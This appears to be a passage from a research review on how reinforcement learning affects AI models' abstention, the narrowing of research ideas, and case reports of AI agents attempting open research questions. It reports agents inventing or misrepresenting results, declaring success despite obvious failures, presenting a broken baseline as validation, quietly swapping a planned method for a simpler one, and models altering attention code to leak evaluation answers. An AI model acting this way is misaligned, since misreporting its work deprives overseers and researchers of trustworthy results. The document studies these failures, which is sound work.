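In AbstentionBench's best-known result, two reasoning models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. This is weaker evidence about RL than it seems, because the developers turned the ordinary models into reasoning models by training them to imitate reasoning text that other models had written, without any further RLVR.

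Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, found a similar gap on 582 grade-school problems from which they had removed one number. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct abstained on 44% of them, while s1.1, which was built from it, abstained on 16%. DeepSeek-R1, which unlike s1.1 went through large-scale RL, abstained on 16.5%. But OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model trained with RL, abstained on 55.7%, compared with 46.9% for the ordinary model GPT-4o. Evidently, a model can become good at reasoning without losing the ability to abstain.

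Fan and colleagues produced this effect by imitation with only 50 examples. After they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it abstained less often on the grade-school problems. The habit of answering could have started in R1's RL training and passed to other models through its text. Equally, imitating any text that always ends in a definite answer might teach the same habit. Today's agents usually get both RL and imitation training, so a low abstention rate in a finished agent can't be traced to RLVR alone.

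The trained models often notice that something is wrong with the question. R1 expressed doubt about whether a problem was solvable in 95.5% of its attempts at the grade-school problems, typically by the second step of its reasoning, but still answered most of them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. This suggests that the models mainly fail to stop after noticing such flaws. Fan and colleagues blame RL that doesn't adequately limit the length of reasoning, though they didn't test this by changing the limit. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) fits their explanation, but its prompt also told the model to stop and abstain as soon as it saw that information was missing.

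Models also fill gaps in financial questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), the question is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Models often pick one interpretation without mentioning the ambiguity. *RealFin* (2026) removes a premise from multiple-choice finance questions so that none of the options follows, and models frequently choose one anyway. These examples show that the behaviour extends beyond mathematics, but they don't compare models before and after RL, so they bear on link 3 rather than link 2.

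### Rewards for declining

Changing the reward can teach models not to answer every question. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the UMWP problems instead of 8%. After the same training, the smallest model refused only 4%. It needed about 30% unanswerable problems before it refused reliably.

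Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the unanswerable factual questions also rose from 9% to 99%, although all the unanswerable problems in training were mathematical. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they measured accuracy only on mathematics and some physics, so the model may have begun refusing factual questions in general, including answerable ones. Either way, a small share of the training data changed behaviour on a very different kind of question, which makes it more believable that training effects spread as link 2 requires.

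*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the current models it tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. Training with GRPO on such questions raised one model's abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6%. GRPO can therefore increase abstention as well as reduce it, depending on what earns the reward. After this training, the model detected missing information in 77.8% of cases, still more often than it abstained. Gu and colleagues then trained models to determine whether a question was answerable before solving it, and to stop immediately if it wasn't. These models abstained in close to 100% of the cases where they detected missing information.

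Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, wanted models to hesitate over problems that have answers but may be too hard for them. They first told 11 leading models that they could abstain and would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, but the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. They then trained smaller models with the reward that Bottman and Oblomkov also use for abstention (1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −λ if wrong). If the model has probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is better than abstaining only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% at λ = 1, about 91% at λ = 10 and about 95% at λ = 20.

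On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, ordinary training left about 15% wrong answers. With λ = 1, the figure fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. At λ = 10, the model temporarily abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles before returning to about 10%. At λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything, which is related to the threshold that Bottman and Oblomkov derive for bluffing. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026), a model might not recover once abstention takes over, because the reward signal vanishes and so does the pull of the KL penalty that should keep the model near its starting point.

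The remedies differ a good deal in what they cost.

| Training | Improvement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 10% unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Refusal on UMWP up from 8% to 85% | Grade-school accuracy down from 90% to 85%, and on a 2023 competition from 57% to 50% |
| Tong and colleagues, reward only for "I don't know", Qwen3-8B | Missing-premise score up from 8.7 to 48.7 | Grade-school accuracy down from 93.9% to 88.0% |
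| The same model with the five-level reward | Score up from 8.7 to 51.7 | Grade-school accuracy down from 93.9% to 91.5% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, λ = 1, harder mathematics | Wrong answers down from 11.4% to 6.25% | Right answers down from 88.6% to 87.6% |
| The same with λ = 10 | Wrong answers down from 11.4% to 2.75% | Right answers down from 88.6% to about 63% |

A mild penalty for wrong answers seems worthwhile here, since it removed almost half of the errors and reduced right answers by only one percentage point. The small advantage of the five-level reward over plain refusal is less certain, because Tong and colleagues scored the benchmark with the same ranking of replies that they had rewarded in training. The five-level reward also lowered grade-school accuracy less than plain refusal did, and that result doesn't depend on the ranking.

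*Abstain-R1* (2026) compares RL with supervised fine-tuning on good refusals as a way to teach refusal. The fine-tuned model handled unanswerable questions best, but it lost accuracy on answerable ones and wrongly refused more of them than any other trained model.

### Rewards for asking

For agents working with a person, asking is usually more useful than refusing, but it also seems harder to teach. During training with the five-level reward, abstention appeared quickly, while asking and conditional answers increased more slowly.

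Training can make agents ask often, but a high rate of asking doesn't show that they ask when it helps. On a set of vague and clear instructions, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods that asked about equally often could differ a lot on this second measure, because some also questioned clear instructions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies vague software requests and warns that extra questions can waste the user's time without improving the result, and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers.

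In research, it matters even more which question the agent asks the user. An agent told to find out whether a model's personality has independent parts might ask which traits to study, and get a quick answer. It would be much better to ask whether unrelated changes to the weights would count as independence, but the user may not know yet. None of these rewards covers a question that the user can answer only after seeing some results.

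### From missing facts to vague goals

A missing-premise problem is a solvable problem with one premise removed. Under Fan and colleagues' definition, the problem must have exactly one valid answer with the premise and not without it. The personality question isn't missing a premise that would give it a single answer. "I don't know" is a good reply to the blackboard problem, but it is useless for a research goal, where the agent should propose a way to make progress. In some case reports, agents also had no option to abstain.

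The problems are also very short. A model answers the blackboard problem in a single response, while a research agent may work for days and see dozens of intermediate results. The agent therefore has many chances to notice that a measure is poor and replace it, but also to settle on an assumption early and forget having made it. Experiments with single answers don't show which tendency would be stronger.

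A more basic difficulty is that the results have a simpler explanation than a preference for checkable questions. RLVR may teach models to prefer any answer over none. Both explanations predict that a trained model will say 37, but they predict different behaviour when every option involves giving an answer, as with a request to make a model write more formally. A model that had learned to narrow would shift towards counting formal words, while one that had only learned to always answer might still work on sentence structure and tone, and report a result that no program could confirm. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to offer a checkable and an uncheckable reading of the same question, accept an answer to either, and measure how often the same model chose the checkable one before and after RLVR.

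## Training experiments with research ideas scored by running them

Developers can also apply RL to research itself if someone supplies a number to improve. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose improvements to AI training methods, ran each proposal as an experiment and used the result as the reward. The average result improved but the best didn't, and on one of the two problems the model ended up proposing the same two ideas almost every time. This bears on link 2, although it concerns which ideas a model proposes for a question the researchers had already chosen.

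### How Si and colleagues scored ideas

The first problem, pre-training, comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Si and colleagues wanted every run to take the same time, so they fixed training at 25 minutes and scored each idea by 1/loss. They then timed the best solution under the contest's original rule. This is operationalisation because they gave a reason for the substitute measure and checked its best result against the original one.

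The second problem is post-training. The baseline program uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and the score is the best validation accuracy reached within a fixed time.

Models could propose any idea on either problem, from a new learning rate to a new architecture. But the researchers locked the evaluation code, partly because models had changed the attention mechanism several times in ways that leaked the words to be predicted.

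The model in training, called the ideator, writes a reasoning trace and then an idea in plain language. A second language model receives only the idea and the baseline code. It drafts ten code changes in parallel and revises any draft that can't be applied to the code, up to twice. The first draft that applies cleanly is run on the GPUs. If the experiment crashes, the idea scores 0.

For RL, the ideator was Qwen3-30B, trained with standard GRPO on a single prompt per problem. Each round used 256 ideas for the post-training problem and 128 for the pre-training problem. Each pre-training idea needed eight GPUs to run, so one round could occupy 1,024 GPUs at once.

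### Average and best results

| | Pre-training (1/loss) | Post-training (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified baseline | 0.307 | 0.480 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.194 | 0.253 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.246, after 68 rounds | 0.343, after 40 rounds |
| Best reward in each round | No clear upward trend | No clear upward trend |

Even at the end of training, the average idea received a lower reward than unchanged code would have. Si and colleagues convert the average rewards for pre-training into losses of 5.150 and 4.066 by taking their reciprocals, but those averages include zeros for crashed runs. The average reward can therefore rise without any better ideas if fewer runs crash. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would have produced the same rise.

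In the first pre-training round, 51 of the 128 ideas proposed one of two changes: replacing RMSNorm (a way of rescaling the values inside the network) with the similar LayerNorm, or averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints. By round 68, this had risen to 119 of 128. Averaging checkpoints is a reasonable idea, and it was part of the best pre-training recipe in the paper. But RL mostly amplified a preference that Qwen already had, much as the two-readings model predicts for narrowing.

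The reasoning traces also became much shorter on both problems, while the ideas stayed about the same length. To find out why, Si and colleagues compared the ideas with the longest 30% and shortest 30% of traces in each of the first 20 rounds. Ideas with long traces were consistently less likely to run. The executor wasn't given the traces, so their length could affect this only through the ideas. Si and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning produced more complex ideas, which were harder for the executor to implement. Their examples of failures from other models fit this explanation, since most involved complicated changes or unavailable software packages.

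### Why safe ideas earned more

The reward strongly favoured ideas that were easy to run. On the pre-training problem, a harmless change that matches the baseline earns 0.307, while the best idea in the paper, which reached a loss of 3.1407, earns 0.318. The improvement adds about 0.011 to the reward, while a crash loses about 27 times as much. An idea that good would have to run more than 96% of the time to earn more on average than a harmless change that always runs. On the post-training problem, the best idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4% and would have to run more than 69% of the time.

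A better executor would reduce this pressure, but perhaps not enough to prevent the collapse. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained models often settle on a few solutions even when others earn nearly the same reward. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) offers one explanation, a rich-get-richer loop. Suppose a model proposes idea A 40% of the time, idea B 10% of the time and ideas that crash the other 50%. If A and B earn the same reward, A gets four times as much reinforcement because it appears four times as often. An update that raises A's share to 50% raises B's only to about 11%.

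The two explanations suggest different remedies. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses this case to test how models choose the next research project. GPT-OSS 120B favoured improving the executor, which the test counted as correct. Claude Opus 4.5 favoured changing the learning objective, on the grounds that over 90% of ideas already ran. But that figure comes from Claude models implementing their own ideas. When GPT-5 implemented Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for the post-training problem, the success rate fell from 84% to 42%, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how often Qwen's ideas ran.

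### Attempted fixes

Si and colleagues tried three changes to the RL recipe, all on the post-training problem.

They first added a random selection of the previous round's ideas and results to each prompt, but stopped when they saw no significant improvement in the early rounds.

Next, they added a reward of up to 0.3 for longer output. The reasoning traces stopped shrinking, but the total reward didn't rise and the ideas didn't improve, so the short reasoning was probably more a symptom of the problem than its cause.

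Finally, they penalised ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round. Similarity between rounds stayed steady and the score generally rose, but not much more than in the main run. A model can also easily avoid this penalty by describing the same change in different words. These runs were short and preliminary, so a longer or better-designed version could still work.

### The same score without training

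The same paper also used the scores to guide an evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The first round samples a batch of ideas. In later rounds, some of the batch are variants of ideas that beat the baseline, and the rest must be completely different from earlier ideas shown in the prompt. The split starts out even and shifts towards variants.

Within ten rounds, the search raised post-training accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On pre-training, the search cut the time to reach the target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry took 2.1 minutes.

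The search differed from the RL runs in too many ways to establish that the score was fine and that training on it caused the collapse. The search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all much stronger models than Qwen3-30B. It also showed them earlier ideas with their results, and asked for some that were completely different. The main RL runs asked for new ideas too, but the prompt included only the baseline code, so the model couldn't see what it had already tried. The RL runs did have more attempts, generating roughly 8,700 pre-training ideas, compared with 800 for each model in the search. A fair comparison would run the same search with Qwen, and also sample Qwen equally often without updating it.

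The search also narrowed. On the post-training problem, Sonnet tried a simpler objective that worked better than GRPO and used it in every later round. It reached its best result in round 2 by tuning settings, then stopped improving. GPT-5 also stopped improving early, and only Opus kept finding better ideas.

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how ideas narrow when a language model repeatedly edits a training program and keeps the edits that improve a fixed metric. The model's own weights did not change. Over 500 steps on four language tasks, the edits continued to differ as text, but the number of distinct kinds of idea fell by 50% to 70%. On the instruction-tuning task, the variety of mechanisms fell from the equivalent of about six equally common categories to about three. All three models tested narrowed, and raising the sampling temperature barely helped.

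So selection by a fixed score can narrow a model's ideas without any RL during the task. The narrowing might still depend on habits from earlier training, because the experiment didn't vary how much RL the models had already received. RL does make the resulting preferences more persistent, because it stores them in the weights, whereas a search stores them in the prompt, where a developer can remove them by starting again.

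*Beneath the Diff* also offers some evidence for link 4, that narrowing harms the research. On a small pre-training task, the ordinary loop reduced loss by 0.142 on its own metric and by 0.058 on separate audit data. A control that drew edits at random from the model's first round of suggestions reduced loss by 0.073 on the loop's metric and by about 0.057 on the audit data, so nearly all the advantage of 300 steps of feedback disappeared on the audit data. On the other three tasks, the loop's advantage over the control on the audit was less than one percentage point.

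The researchers then favoured neglected kinds of edit and rejected near-repeats, which raised the share of the gain that carried over to the audit data from 44% to 71%, averaged over the four tasks. Simply undoing changes when the audit results fell too far behind raised it to 67%, with little effect on variety. Narrow ideas therefore seem to account for part of the problem, but a loop can also overfit its metric while its ideas remain varied.

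### Changing what RL rewards

Several newer methods change the objective that Si and colleagues used. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) favours the best result over the average by maximising the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and β controls how much the best results count. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes this objective in a form that approaches the average reward as β approaches 0 and the maximum reward as β grows.

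The harmless pre-training idea always scores 0.307, while a bold idea that scores 0.318 but crashes half the time would average only 0.159. With β = 100, however, the bold idea's value on the reward scale is about 0.311, so training would favour it. A large β makes training unstable early on. The method also starts new attempts from the best earlier solutions, as a search does.

*REI* (2026) groups ideas into families of methods and corrects the imbalance in reward between families. Rewording an idea can evade the word-overlap penalty, but the reworded idea still belongs to the same family. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) returns to the nanoGPT speedrun and rewards improvement per unit of time. Its method reached a lower loss than ordinary RL within the same time budget, but that doesn't show that the agent's ideas were more varied.

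Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) trained on many problems instead of one. In *Scientist World*, they converted 1,000 papers into research environments and used RL on measured outcomes to train a small model to propose ideas. Its score rose by 158%. When a leading model implemented its ideas, they matched leading models' ideas on the median held-out environment. RL from experimental results can therefore improve ideas on problems the model hasn't seen. But Si and colleagues' training also raised the average, so this gain doesn't contradict their finding about the best ideas.

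Together, the follow-ups suggest that the collapse comes from ordinary GRPO on a single prompt rather than from checkable rewards in general. A study would overturn the result only if it showed the best idea improving on the same two problems while the ideas stayed varied.

### Who chooses the metric

None of these remedies affects the choice of question. Replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm may be unoriginal, but it directly answers a request for a lower loss and doesn't substitute a different question. Si and colleagues had already chosen the measure of better pre-training, so their experiment can't show whether RL changes how a model chooses one.

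Developers now automate that decision as well. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes agents that search about 300,000 links between papers and code for experiments that run on an ordinary processor within 5 to 10 minutes. Another agent then chooses a measurable objective and writes the task. Its instructions name the code the solver may edit, the baseline and target scores, the reward formula and the exact evaluation command, along with hints from the paper. When a higher score is better, the reward is

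R = (score − baseline) / (target − baseline), limited to between 0 and 1

With a baseline of 70% and a target of 80%, a result of 76% gets a reward of 0.6. A harmless change that stays at 70% gets 0, the same as a crash, whereas Si and colleagues' reward gave a large bonus just for running. A breakthrough beyond the target gets no extra reward, so 95% scores the same as 80%.

The K2 team placed about 870 of these tasks in a simulated research community, where agents also worked on other problems, and used records of the agents' work in mid-training. The model learns to imitate the records at that stage and does not receive the score as a reward. Other environments built from papers, such as Replica, have no single metric. Replica grades replications with a rubric.

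Lu and colleagues selected papers in a way that left out some research questions. They began with 124,816 papers and removed those of low quality and those that mainly contributed theory, a dataset, a benchmark or a single finding. A paper on whether personality traits are independent would probably be removed, because it would contribute a finding rather than a higher score. For each remaining paper, an agent fixed the metric, the settings that must stay the same and the permitted kinds of solution. Lu and colleagues also rated how open each task was from 0 to 100. Even a task rated 100, where the solver can choose any method, specifies what counts as success.

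## Case reports: agents given open research questions

The training tasks in the previous section all specified what would count as success. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents two research questions with no score to improve. Researchers who had already worked on those questions graded the resulting papers and rejected both. One agent failed to build the detector the researchers wanted and then argued that no such detector could exist. The runs are good evidence for link 3, that agents narrow open research goals.

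### Shadow evaluation

Kirgis and colleagues call their method shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the question. But the reviewers also know that an AI did the work, and they may prefer their own approach. Several of the same researchers argue for small, detailed studies of this type in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, because benchmarks favour precisely specified tasks that can be graded automatically.

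Both questions came from submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to subagents. Each run had $3,000 in API credits, further credits for GPUs, a virtual machine with web access, and an initial limit of five days. The team added a sixth day after both agents had submitted drafts that their own review subagents rated a weak reject. The team also fixed a software fault and asked the agents to rewrite their papers to be more readable, but gave no hints about either question.

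| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

A paper needs an overall score of at least 4 for even a borderline acceptance.

### The TabPFN run

TabPFN is one of a family of models that make predictions from tables. A hospital might give such a model the records of 1,000 past patients with known outcomes and 200 new patients without them. The model predicts the new patients' outcomes in one pass, without retraining. If the new patients differ from the past ones, its accuracy can fall without warning.

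The task was to design a detector that raises an alarm when the model's accuracy is materially worse on the new rows than on the old ones. The detector could use the model's internal activations and gradients, the labelled old rows and the unlabelled new ones. It was meant to ignore harmless changes, such as when the new patients are older but the model still predicts their outcomes well. The researchers also wanted the design to depend on a feature specific to this family of models, so that the same idea would be impossible or work worse on an ordinary classifier.

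This question is fairly well defined. Anyone who later obtains the labels can check whether the alarm went off at the right times, so the task mostly has Simon's first mark, a definite test for a proposed solution. The run is therefore a weaker test of link 3 than it first appears, because link 3 concerns goals that lack a definite test for solutions.

The agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could exist. The draft went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each round ended in a weak reject. A test on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the paper's negative finding, but the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. It submitted the final version with two hours and 59% of its API budget remaining.

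Most of the experiments used real tables that the agent had altered artificially. These artificial shifts were a reasonable stand-in for natural ones at first, because the agent knew exactly what it had changed. Late in the run, the agent also tried natural shifts. The detector it finally recommended had an AUROC of 0.76 on the artificial shifts but only 0.60 on the natural ones. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The agent was right to test on natural shifts, but it did so too late to rebuild the study around the result.

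The first half of the negative claim concerns cases in which the inputs stay the same but their relation to the labels changes. The agent created such cases by shifting every label along by one, so that with three classes, 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. The model's accuracy then collapses, but no detector could detect the change, because the new rows come without labels and are the same as they would have been without the shift. This half of the claim is true, and it follows from the set-up without any experiment. It doesn't answer the researchers' question, because they wanted a detector for the harmful shifts that do leave traces in the unlabelled data.

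The second half of the claim was that, when the inputs do change, signals from inside the model are no better than methods that work with any classifier. The agent had tried a handful of signals, including the model's attention to the labelled rows. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called the step from those failures to a general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy. This is substitution, because the agent tested whether these signals work and presented the result as an answer to whether any signal can work. Nguyen also wrote that, in his experience, these signals don't work. A paper that claimed only that these signals don't work would have been correct, but probably of little interest.

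This substitution only partly fits the argument about RLVR. A preference for checkable questions could explain why the agent ran small tests with clear outcomes. It doesn't explain why the agent then drew the broad conclusion that no detector can exist, which is much harder to check than a working detector would have been.

The researchers had also asked for an approach that depended on TabPFN's special features, but the recommended detector used only the model's output predictions, so it would work with any classifier. Nguyen judged it to be either an existing method or part of one.

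### The Personas run

The second run was on the personality question of whether a developer can measure and control traits as positions in a structured "trait space" by changing the model's weights. This question is far vaguer than the TabPFN question.

The agent planned to compare three methods and budgeted 42 hours for exploration. It quickly tested the first method, saw some basic positive results and dropped the other two, ending its exploration after about five hours. The team had seen agents commit too early in pilot runs, so it had told agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

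The agent set out to show that traits carry over to behaviours it hadn't trained for. An early test found no such effect, so it switched to reporting a negative finding and repeated the experiment on several models of different sizes. The first internal review gave the paper 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer demanded. One of these gave a rival steering method the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. In the extra day, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method and recorded that it failed.

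To measure independence, the agent fine-tuned a model for each trait, subtracted the original weights and treated the difference as the trait's direction. It then compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Two runs for the same trait gave more similar directions than runs for different traits. This measure is defensible, and the agent compared its results with random directions. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, also wanted a comparison with a model fine-tuned on general instructions. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the structure comes from the traits and how much from fine-tuning in general.

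The choice of traits is more doubtful. The agent picked five (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason. Africa suggested starting from an established scheme such as OCEAN, the five broad traits of personality psychology. The agent's own reviewer had already objected that the traits were nearly unrelated by choice, "the friendliest possible case". Finding unrelated directions for traits chosen to look unrelated is only weak evidence about personality in general. The agent did try ten traits, an appropriate test of that choice, but its results didn't extend to them. The narrowing was operationalisation up to that point, but keeping the original five at the centre of the paper moved it towards substitution.

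The paper's main measure of trait strength was a count of words from a fixed list, which was potentially circular. The internal reviewer also asked how such a list could measure verbosity rather than topic. The agent partly revised its approach by using language models as judges to corroborate some of the runs, but the word count remained the primary measure. Relying on it was substitution because the paper treated higher counts as evidence of control over a trait.

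Africa noticed the same pattern over the whole run, writing in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." In a side comment that he wouldn't have included in a conference review, he also said the paper missed the point of his team's own work, which was partly to create a space that developers could search when training new personas. But the task description didn't mention searching such a space, so this shortfall doesn't show a habit of narrowing.

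For link 4, the reviews suggest that narrowing harmed the research. Nguyen gave the lowest possible score for quality and cited the leap from a few failed signals. Africa listed the word count and the choice of traits among the main weaknesses. Both reviewers also complained about confusing writing and a lack of new results, so the low overall scores don't measure the effect of narrowing alone.

### How the agents handled criticism

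The review subagent saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Across fifteen rounds in the two runs, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Nguyen and Africa later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They could have asked a subagent with no knowledge of the failed approaches to begin again, but they rarely did.

Both agents stopped after another rejection with more than half of their API budget unspent. Agents working simply to satisfy a checker might have continued until the reviewer accepted the paper or the budget ran out. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which a program could easily have checked. But both agents gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports. Their behaviour fits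 a bias towards favourable verdicts in some places and inattention in others.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, such as deceiving a reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. The agents started with marketable claims but gave them up when experiments failed. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught the problem before the final draft each time. Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reward hacking, since an agent can report every experiment honestly and still answer a narrower question than the one it was given.

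Kirgis and colleagues also required the agents to write a paper, and they acknowledge that this may have led the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result. They think a human researcher might have dropped the approach much earlier, while there was still time and money to try another. This is plausible, but no human attempted the question under the same limits.

### A second model and a survey of expectations

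To find out whether OpenClaw was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own program for running agents. They kept the same time and API budgets. Whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and the work resumed.

This agent spent its $3,000 differently from the first, using it up in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of that time trying different hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate solution only once most of the budget was gone. A few hundred dollars remained for writing. It produced another negative finding from experiments that were too small, and its paper had badly formatted figures and no appendices. But the agent had recorded its hypotheses in advance and found a dataset with a real-world shift, which the first agent had mostly done without.

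The repeat makes it less likely that one model or one program caused the poor results. It is weaker evidence of a shared habit of narrowing, because the two agents ended up with underpowered experiments for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol explored for too long relative to its budget, while the Personas agent stopped exploring almost at once.

Twelve of the paper's coauthors predicted the results before the runs, without seeing the research questions. Ten expected the agent to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the other two said it would depend. The survey question listed both trivialising the research question and running underpowered experiments as examples of shortcuts, so the answers don't show how many expected narrowing in particular. The group's median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%.

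Some of their other predictions were wrong. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents solved almost every technical problem themselves. Seven of eleven expected selective reporting of results, but the log analysis found none. So the researchers were willing to report results that contradicted the group's expectations. They warn that they may have noticed expected failures more readily than others, and that the core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

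The logs show that the agents narrowed their questions and in what order events occurred, including which objections the agents had received before they kept a poor measure. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, because they had only finished models and couldn't vary their training. They don't attribute the failures to RLVR, and they disagree about what went wrong. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see poor reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", which means being unable to let go of an early conclusion.

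### Four earlier attempts and a change of method

The cause is easier to trace when an agent abandons a detailed plan, because the log records what was happening at the time. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report four attempts to go from a research idea to a finished paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the ideas and planned the experiments, and Claude Code, running models older than Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the programs. Three of the attempts failed. A recurring problem was what Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift, where the agent replaces the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one when it meets a technical obstacle.

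The plan in one project was to combine a world model with a planner and train them together. The world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action when outcomes are partly random. The planner searches through a tree of possible futures. Planning errors would adjust the world model, so that it learned to be accurate about the events that matter most for decisions.

The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training program supplied them in batches. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps, and the computing service cut off long jobs. Claude Code treated the slowness as a fault in the design. It removed the tree search and rewrote the program as an actor-critic method, a standard approach in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The new version kept part of the joint training but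 dropped the main innovation.

Claude Code recorded the change and gave efficiency as its reason, which is part of what operationalisation requires. But the program's name still referred to tree search. A separate evaluation agent pointed out that the name was misleading and that the change needed to be documented. Without that check, a paper might have presented results from the simpler method as evidence about the planned one, which would have been substitution. The simplified experiment couldn't test the idea anyway, because the task was so easy that both the new method and the baseline had a catastrophe rate of zero.

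The agent replaced its planned method because of a time limit. The planned method was slower and harder to implement than its replacement, but no harder to verify. This episode therefore lends little support to the idea that agents avoid goals they can't check. It fits the simpler explanation that agents under pressure choose whatever they can get to run.

Another project tried to train a world model to reproduce how a vision-language model perceives an image, rather than the image's individual pixels. Its baseline program passed zeros in place of the real rewards, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The baseline scored 95% below established results, yet the agent reported that its method had matched the baseline and that this validated the hypothesis. The comparison was easy to check, but the broken baseline made it meaningless. A third project, on cooperation in the card game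 Hanabi, produced code with a note that it wasn't expected to reach impressive scores. The agent at least disclosed this simplification, which the researchers had encouraged by asking for the whole implementation in a single file.

The fourth project resembles the TabPFN run but turned out better. Its goal was to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The idea was to sample several answers to a prompt and measure how much their meanings differ, using semantic entropy:

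H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the share of answers with each meaning. If two of five answers refuse, two comply and one hedges, H is about 1.05. If all five refuse, H is 0. The agents expected jailbreaks to produce conflicting answers and therefore a high score.

The detector missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks. An agent responsible for revisions then changed the question from how to detect jailbreaks to why this method missed them. It found that well-trained models often refuse in nearly identical words, which gives a score close to 0 and makes the prompt look safe. This accounted for 73% to 97% of the misses. The paper's conclusion covers only the version of semantic entropy it tested. Unlike the TabPFN agent, this agent stated that it had changed the question and explained the failure, so I would class the change as an open revision of the goal rather than substitution.

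Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this paper. Its standard differs from that of NeurIPS, so the acceptance doesn't show that this system was better at research. Trehan and Chopra had also chosen the project because it looked feasible, which they put ahead of novelty, so human researchers had narrowed the range of questions before the agents began.

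Trehan and Chopra also found that their agents regularly declared success despite obvious failures. They suspect the cause is training on human preferences, which rewards models for being agreeable, but they didn't test this with an experiment. They tried each idea only once or twice and didn't measure how often each failure occurred.

### Tests with newer models

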